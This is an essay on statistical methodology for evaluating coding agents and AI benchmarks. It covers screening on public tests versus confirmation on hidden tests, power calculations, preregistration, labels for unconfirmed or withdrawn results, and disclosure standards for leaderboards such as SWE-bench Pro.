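In the prompt study, the treatment unlocked 10 units, the content-free placebo 12, the mismatched placebo 8 and the baseline 7. In the training study, the treatment and the baseline each unlocked 8 and the placebo unlocked 10. Neither treatment met all its thresholds, so İşcan never ran the hidden tests.

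In the prompt study, the treatment beat the baseline by three units, which met the threshold. With only that comparison, İşcan would have opened the hidden tier, but a placebo prompt without any error information beat the treatment. In a pilot run, İşcan discovered that the placebo was also accidentally missing the task description, which would have made it very easy to beat. İşcan corrected it before the main run.

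Stopping at the public tier carries some risk because the hidden tests might rank the arms differently, but the risk was small in this case. A program had to pass both tiers to count, so the hidden tests could only reduce each arm's total. Even if the treatment kept all 10 of its units, the content-free placebo would have had to lose at least seven of its 12 for the treatment to lead by five. In an earlier stage of the same project, 35 of the 48 units unlocked on the public tier also passed the hidden one.

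The study's larger weakness is its low power. Each comparison rested on only four to eight units that one arm unlocked and the other did not. With six such units, the treatment can reach a net lead of five only by winning all six. A treatment that wins three-quarters of such units in the long run would do this just 18% of the time. The results therefore don't support the treatment, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit.

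### A study that scored both tiers

İşcan's June 2026 preprint, *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used the hidden tests. An earlier run, which served as the screen, had suggested that a model does better when it starts again (blind resampling) than when it sees its failed program and tries to correct it. İşcan made this one of three preregistered hypotheses and tested it with new outputs.

The study covered 290 units from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each unit, none of eight stored attempts had passed the public tests. Five kinds of prompt each produced four new programs per unit, for a total of 5,800. A unit now counted as unlocked only if the same program passed both tiers.

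| What the prompt added to the task | Passed the public tier | Passed both tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 42 | 26 |
| Failed code and facts from running it | 35 | 26 |
| Facts only | 23 | 15 |
| Failed code and generic advice | 15 | 11 |
| Failed code only | 13 | 8 |

The facts were up to six public test cases that the failed program got wrong. Blind resampling led the version with code and facts by seven units on the public tier, but the two tied when the hidden tests were included. The public tier would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing between them, although it correctly showed that the version with only the failed code did badly.

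Blind resampling unlocked 25 units that the failed-code prompt did not, and the failed-code prompt unlocked seven that blind resampling did not. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores units on which both arms had the same outcome. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the remaining 32 units would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The one-sided p-value is the probability that at least 25 of 32 fair tosses come up heads:

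$$p=\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{k=25}^{32}\binom{32}{k}=\frac{4{,}514{,}873}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296}\approx 0.00105.$$

Because there were three hypotheses, İşcan applied Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive among them. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. The comparison between blind resampling and failed code had the second-smallest p-value, so its corrected value is 0.0021.

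The other two hypotheses also passed. Failed code with facts beat failed code alone by 21 units to 3, and failed code with generic advice by 22 to 7. The second comparison is better evidence that the content of the facts helped, because both prompts had the same failed code and the same number of bullet points.

#### Fresh outputs, but mostly old tasks

With the new outputs, blind resampling had a net lead of 18 units over failed code, the same as in the earlier run, where it led by 28 to 10. This is good evidence that the lead did not come from a lucky set of outputs. But the confirmation used the same 290 units that had suggested the hypothesis, so it can't show that the effect holds on other tasks.

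To check for this, İşcan ran the experiment on 60 more units. Blind resampling won by two units to one. Code with facts beat failed code by three to two but lost to code with generic advice by three to one. The sample was too small to settle anything. Only three units decided the blind resampling comparison, and winning all three would have a 1 in 8 probability by chance, so the result could not have reached significance. İşcan kept only the task-model pairs separate, so a task in this sample could also have appeared in the main one with a different model.

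After the experiment, İşcan defined a subgroup of 109 units whose best stored program already passed at least a third of its public tests. In this subgroup, code with facts led blind resampling by ten units (p = 0.015). İşcan then ran new outputs on 69 such units, in a follow-up without preregistration. Code with facts led blind resampling by six units (p = 0.073) and the placebo by only one, which İşcan describes as a failure to replicate. However, the lead over blind resampling only fell from 9.2 to 8.7 percentage points, and the smaller sample explains part of the weaker p-value. The near-tie with the placebo is a stronger reason to doubt that the facts were responsible.

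#### How far to trust the two studies

Both studies are preprints by a single author, and they test very small models on short exercises that those models mostly fail. Larger models may use error information much better. The June result is statistically stronger because it rests on 32 deciding units instead of four to eight, and because the June study used both tiers.

İşcan's preregistration for June was internal, with timestamps from version control instead of an outside registry. The study's automatic checks also reported a failure after the main run, because 34 of 7,000 outputs were identical to outputs from the earlier run. İşcan traced these to identical prompts with different random seeds, then changed the rule so that such matches no longer counted as failures. The explanation is reasonable and İşcan kept the original verdict on record, but the rule change came after the data existed.

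Both studies use the EvalPlus tests as their hidden tier. These tests were already public, and İşcan does not call them an untouched holdout. Keeping them closed in July still prevented İşcan from searching the hidden results for a comparison that favoured the treatment after the planned comparisons had failed.

### Three partitions

Xu and Chen divide their data into three parts in studies of automated harness search. Their main search program, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt and keeps versions that score better. The tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions rather than programming, but they involve the same problem of selecting from many versions.

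In the first two studies, Xu and Chen split the items into search (40%), replication (20%) and test (40%) partitions. GEPA could use only the search partition. The questions about ageing include several rows of data about the same people, so they kept each person's data within one partition. They froze their rules before running anything on the replication or test items. In the second study, they also recorded the selected prompts and the replication results before the first test run.

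| | İşcan, July | İşcan, June | Xu and Chen, first two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ideas came from | Earlier experiments | An earlier run on the same 290 units | The search partition |
| Intermediate check | Public tests, with required leads | None | The replication partition |
| Final check | Hidden tests, never run | Public and hidden tests, with fresh outputs | The test partition |
| Could the intermediate check prevent the final one? | Yes | Not applicable | No |

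Xu and Chen used the replication partition to label their final results as replicated or not, so this did not reduce their use of the test partition. Of 44 verdicts on the first three hypotheses, 43 were the same on both partitions and one was inconclusive on replication.

Most comparisons used a margin of five percentage points, set in advance. For example, one hypothesis was that turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning is not meaningfully worse than using a more elaborate harness. It passed if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above −5 points, failed if the whole interval lay below −5, and was otherwise inconclusive. The inconclusive category keeps a small sample from making two systems look equally good.

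Fresh data cannot expose a fault that is present in every partition. Xu and Chen's project began with a harness improvement that had been confirmed on another set of items. An audit later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. To measure how often this happens, Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults into working evaluations, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, replication reproduced the false result, with a distortion of more than five points, in the same direction as the original and of similar size.

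A confirmed gain can also depend on a weak baseline. With two prompts that GEPA had found, the model Qwen3-14B scored 34 points higher on the test partition of the ageing questions than without them, and the gain held on the replication partition. But the model scored 54.0% and 54.5% with the two prompts, while always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. The hypothesis should therefore compare the system with the strongest simple alternative as well as with its previous version. For a coding agent, that alternative might be the same model with the same number of independent attempts.

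### How large the hidden tier must be

A hidden tier has to be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the team would adopt its new instruction for a gain of five points but not for two, it should make the tier large enough to detect a five-point gain.

When both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solves can show which is better. Let *d* be the share of such tasks and δ the true difference in solve rates. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number of tasks needed is roughly

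$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{6.2\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean, and adding another 0.842 standard errors gives the test 80% power. To detect a difference half as large, the team needs four times as many tasks.

| Smallest difference that matters | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
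| 10 points | 60 | 120 | 250 |
| 5 points | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 3,100 | 6,200 |

The team can estimate *d* from the public tier without using the hidden one. It should not take δ from there, because an idea that passed a screen probably looks better than it is. In a June study, for example, İşcan planned for 38 deciding units and assumed that blind resampling would win 73.7% of them, as in the earlier run. That gave it a 72% chance of winning at least 27, the number needed to pass the strictest step of Holm's correction. If the true effect was half as large, the power for the study's two main hypotheses fell to between 16% and 38%.

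By the same formula, the July study was too small for its own thresholds. Two comparisons required a lead of five units out of 40, or 12.5 points, and in each, one arm succeeded and the other failed on 15% of the units. At that rate, detecting a true 12.5-point lead with 80% power takes about 60 units. If the true lead equals the required one, a study will reach the threshold only about half the time, so the threshold should be lower than the gain the team hopes to detect.

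The number of ideas that reach the hidden tier also affects how many tasks it needs. To keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%, the team can divide that 5% by the number of tests it will run. With *d* = 20% and a five-point difference, the hidden tier needs about 500 tasks for one test, 700 for three and 1,070 for 20. Screening ideas first therefore lets the team use a smaller hidden tier and consult it less often.

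These numbers assume that the tasks are independent. The 290 units in the June study covered only 202 different tasks, because several models attempted some of the same tasks. When İşcan grouped the results by task, the advantage of blind resampling over failed code had a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 10.0 points. Tasks from one repository may be related in the same way, so a hidden tier drawn from a few projects contains less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Extra test cases for existing tasks make the grading more accurate but do not increase *n*.

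The public tier also needs to be reasonably large, or the screen will mostly select versions that scored well by luck. Xu and Chen cite experiments by Hu and Tang in which repeatedly keeping the better-scoring version inflated the final score by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by far less when it had 256.

Existing private benchmarks can detect only fairly large differences. If two agents disagree on 20% of tasks, the 276 commercial tasks of SWE-bench Pro can reliably detect a difference of about 6.7 points, and its 858 held-out tasks can detect a difference of about 3.8 points. A team that expects a new instruction to add two points would learn little from either set and would do better to save its one attempt for a larger change.

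## Reporting screening results apart from final claims

A team can usefully publish a screening result before confirming it, but readers need to be able to tell which kind of result they are reading, because screening and confirmation support different claims.

| Stage reached | What the author can claim | What would be an overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Screen passed, hidden tier unopened | The idea deserves a confirmation test | The idea works on hidden tests |
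| Screen failed, hidden tier unopened | The screen failed to confirm the expected gain, so testing stopped | The idea doesn't work, or makes no difference |
| Confirmation passed | The gain holds on the hidden tier, with this size and this interval | The gain will hold for other kinds of task |
| Confirmation failed | The hidden tier failed to confirm the gain | The gain on the public tier still stands |

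### "Failed to confirm"

Before the July study of error information, İşcan committed to describing a positive but non-significant difference as "failed to confirm", never as "refuted". Under the same plan, failing to beat the content-free placebo would falsify the treatment. The treatment finished two units behind the placebo, but İşcan still claims only a failure to confirm.

The cautious wording is better. With only six deciding units, a treatment that wins 60% of such units in the long run would still fail to win a majority 46% of the time, so this result should not have counted as a falsification under the plan.

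A tie doesn't show that two systems are equally good either. In the training study, the treatment and the baseline each unlocked eight units, including four that the other missed. The treatment thus unlocked four of the eight units on which they differed, which gives a 95% interval of 16% to 84% for its long-run share of such units. The data are compatible with a true lead of about five units for either system, which is more than the four-unit lead the study required.

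To claim equivalence, a researcher must choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking a 90% interval. If two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, as these did, about 220 tasks are needed for that interval to fit within five percentage points either way, even if the systems tie exactly. İşcan had 40 units and did not claim equivalence.

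### Labels for unopened and withdrawn results

İşcan calls a success on the public tests alone a "screening unlock", never a true unlock. In the earlier stage, 35 of the 48 public successes also passed the hidden tests, so counting all 48 as true unlocks would have overstated the total by more than a third.

İşcan labels hidden results that were never generated "not spent" and does not count them as failures. Recording them as zeros would suggest that the programs had run and failed. Programs that ran but timed out or could not be parsed do count as failures. Dropping these would inflate a score. If an agent solves 106 of 200 tasks and ten of its failures are timeouts, leaving out the ten raises its score from 53% to 56%.

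İşcan also uses separate fields to record whether the treatment met its thresholds (the statistical verdict) and whether the experiment ran as intended (the audit verdict). In the training study, the statistical verdict was null and the audit was clean. One audit check confirmed that switching off the trained adapter restored the model's original output exactly. Without such a check, the null result could have meant that the adapter had never loaded. Under İşcan's rules, a failed audit blocks a positive claim however good the statistics look.

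The same paper still reports its withdrawn gain of 6.0 percentage points beside the result that replaced it. The figures are differences in the share of public tests that the best program passed.

| Record | Programs drawn per task by the adaptive method | Lead over the best fixed setting | Lead over random choice of settings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 6.0 points (p = 0.014) | 0.1 points (p = 0.45) | Withdrawn |
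| Replacement | 8 | 2.2 points (p = 0.20) | −0.2 points (p = 0.62) | Null |

The original record already showed that a control that chose its settings at random did almost as well as the adaptive method, so adapting to earlier results could hardly explain the six points.

The withdrawn figure stays on record, so a reader who sees it elsewhere can find out what happened to it, and anyone counting the analyses İşcan tried can include the one behind it. However, the underlying records are available only on request, so most readers have to trust that the list of corrections is complete.

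### A model report

Suppose a team tries 40 variants of a coding agent on 200 public tasks, and the best one solves 122 of them (61%). The team freezes that variant and runs it once on 200 hidden tasks, where it solves 106 (53%). A justified headline would be:

> The agent solved 53% of 200 hidden tasks in a single evaluation (95% interval: 46% to 60%).

The next sentence should say that the team chose this agent from 40 variants by its score on 200 public tasks, which was 61%. A misleading headline would be:

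> Our agent solves 61% of coding tasks, with its performance confirmed on a hidden test set.

The team ran a hidden test, but the score was 53%, and 61% lies just outside the interval. Averaging the two scores to get 57% is no better, because it brings back half of the selection bias that the hidden test was meant to remove.

The team should also be cautious in explaining the eight-point gap. If the 40 variants were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the highest scorer would raise the public score by about 7.6 points on average, so luck could account for nearly all of the gap. The hidden tasks could also be harder, or the chosen variant could be fitted to the public tests.

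The interval reflects chance in which tasks ended up in the hidden set, assuming that the tasks are independent. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't reduce this uncertainty the way extra tasks do. With three attempts per task, the team would have 600 results, and treating them as 600 separate tasks would shrink the margin from about seven points to four. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the extra attempts add no information about other tasks. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse epigenomic data, avoids this error by averaging three attempts on each task, then computing the interval from the task averages.

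#### Claiming to beat a baseline

These scores don't yet show that the agent is better than any other. Suppose the team's previous agent scored 55% on the public tasks. Comparing that with 61% favours the new agent, because the team picked it for its high public score. Comparing 55% with 53% may be unfair to the new agent, because the hidden tasks may be harder. The team needs to run both agents on the same hidden tasks, with the same harness and the same number of attempts.

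Even then, the two totals are not enough. Suppose the old agent solves 96 of the hidden tasks (48%), ten fewer than the new one. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks only one of the agents solves.

| Tasks only the new agent solves | Tasks only the old agent solves | Lead | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 points | 0.006 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 points | 0.077 |

A 12 to 2 split is good evidence that the new agent is better, but with a 25 to 15 split, the same five-point lead could easily be luck. The team should therefore publish both counts with the scores, which it can do without revealing any hidden task.

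### What a reader needs to know

The headline is only as informative as the details that come with it. For the model report, a short table would be enough.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variants tried | 40, all scored on the public tier |
| Access to the tests | The developers and the agent could read the public tests; only the evaluator could read the hidden ones |
| Earlier uses of the hidden tier | None |
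| Harness and date | The versions of the model and harness, the attempts per task and the dates of the runs |
| Excluded tasks | None, or a list of numbers and reasons, stating whether the team decided before seeing scores |
| Scores | 61% public and 53% hidden, with 200 tasks in each tier and an interval for the hidden score |

Readers can't tell the best of 40 scores from a single attempt unless they know how many variants were tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that selective disclosure of private test results biased Chatbot Arena's rankings.

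A report needs to give the harness's name and version because the score depends on both the model and the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research in which the choice of harness affected scores more than the choice of model and reversed some rankings. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, is a good example of disclosure. It covers 12 models in five harnesses and gives each harness's version, the number of attempts, and the run dates, 7 to 20 November 2026. Its developers also explain that they left out one of the 60 combinations because running that model reliably would have required changes to the harness, and the results would no longer have been comparable.

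Dates matter because companies can change or withdraw the models they host. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, records when each model was first used and keeps the outputs. It scores all the outputs with one version of the grading program, so changes to the grader can't create differences between models. As controls, it reports that the reference solution earns full marks on all 109 tasks and that an agent that does nothing earns zero.

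A count of earlier uses should include repeat runs of the same system. In *ClawProBench* (2026), some models have several valid runs on a fixed holdout of 68 workplace-style scenarios. Ranking models by their best run favours those with more runs, but averaging the runs doesn't. *ClawProBench* reports results under alternative rules so that this choice doesn't decide the ranking unnoticed.

### A real leaderboard

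Scale AI's page for the commercial tasks of SWE-bench Pro explains who can access each of the benchmark's three task sets, names SWE-Agent as the harness, and gives public and commercial scores for two models. But it gives two different public scores for each model.

| Model | Public score, in the comparison with SWE-bench Verified | Public score, in the comparison with the commercial set | Commercial score |
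|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23.1% | 22.7% | 17.8% |

The two versions differ by at most about three tasks, with no explanation in either passage. The scores may come from separate runs or from slightly different sets of tasks. A date and a task count beside each score would probably show why they differ.

The scores in the table alone don't justify the claim that Opus 4.1 is better than GPT-5 on private code. GPT-5 is slightly ahead in both versions of the public score, while Opus 4.1 leads by about eight of the 276 commercial tasks. If the models' results differed on 20% of those tasks, this lead would be only about one standard error.

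The held-out set of 858 tasks, which Scale AI keeps for "future analysis and internal evaluations", needs a more precise label. "Not spent" would be accurate only if nobody had run a system on these tasks. If Scale AI has used them internally, the accurate label would be "used, results unpublished", with the number of runs.

No leaderboard operator alone can supply every item in the list. Scale AI can count the runs on its own hidden tasks, but only a model's developer knows how many versions it tried on the public tasks. The operator would have to ask the developer for that number and label it as self-reported.

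### Ganhotra's audit trail

Faults in the benchmark, which the list above mostly omits, can also make a score misleading. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The essay, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, describes an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model because a sales presentation quotes a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The director doesn't know that the benchmark has contamination problems or that OpenAI has abandoned it.

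Under Ganhotra's proposal, every published score would come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated requirements its tests assume
- what its developers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

The second score would be particularly useful for SWE-bench Pro. In one of its reviews, OpenAI judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't use that review to recalculate a score. If an agent solves 439 of the 731 tasks, or 60%, its score on the 531 tasks not judged broken could be anywhere from 45% to 83%, depending on how many of its successes were on the broken ones.

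Ganhotra also wants the norm to cover companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its Expert-SWE (Internal) benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how OpenAI had built or checked the benchmark. Such a score may be accurate, but customers cannot assess it.

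Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score prominently and cautioned about memorisation in a footnote. Readers can learn from the footnote that the score may be too high, but not by how much. A second score on unaffected tasks would help them judge the size of the error.

The audit trail and the disclosure list address different problems. In the model report, even if the public tier were perfectly audited, its 61% would still be the score of the best of 40 variants. The team could also disclose all 40 variants and test the winner only once, yet still get a poor estimate because the hidden tests reject correct programs. A full audit trail for a hidden tier is hard to publish because listing the requirements its tests assume could reveal the tests. The keeper could instead publish the number of faulty tasks and the score excluding them, and let an outside auditor check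 the details.

### When the confirmation never comes

İşcan planned to open the hidden tier whenever the screen succeeded, so it could stay closed only after a disappointing result. A team can abuse this arrangement by publicising a favourable screen and promising a confirmation that it never runs. The temptation is considerable because confirmation will often lower the score and may remove the claim altogether. In the earlier example with 20 ideas, a team that announced every idea that passed the screen would be wrong more often than right.

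İşcan's project includes an experimental system for learning from program errors. İşcan postponed the system's validity test after an early check found no useful signal. İşcan labels the test "deferred" and warns against treating the system as validated until someone has run the test. The label is accurate but sets no deadline, so the test could remain deferred indefinitely.

One possible safeguard is a dated commitment. When a team announces a screening result, it would also publish a hash of the frozen system, identify the hidden tier, state the passing threshold, and set a date for the result. The model report's first announcement might then read:

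> Screening result: 61% on 200 public tasks, the best of 40 variants. Hidden tier: not spent. Confirmation due by 15 December.

If the date passed without a result, "not spent" would change to "overdue", and any leaderboard listing the score would remove it from the ranking. *ClawProBench* already has part of this system, since its holdout has a name dated 11 May 2026 and the released files have hashes. These records fix the contents of the holdout, but they don't commit anyone to publishing a result.

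A deadline should not force a team to run the hidden tests on an idea it has abandoned. The team could instead withdraw its screening claim as prominently as it made it. But a team could run the hidden tests secretly, dislike the score and report that it had withdrawn the idea beforehand. To prevent this, someone outside the team has to hold the tests and log every run.

A dated commitment does not stop a company from advertising its public score without ever mentioning confirmation. Leaderboard operators could list such scores in a separate, unranked column. Before choosing a tool, customers could also ask for its hidden score and how many variants the company tested to get its public score.
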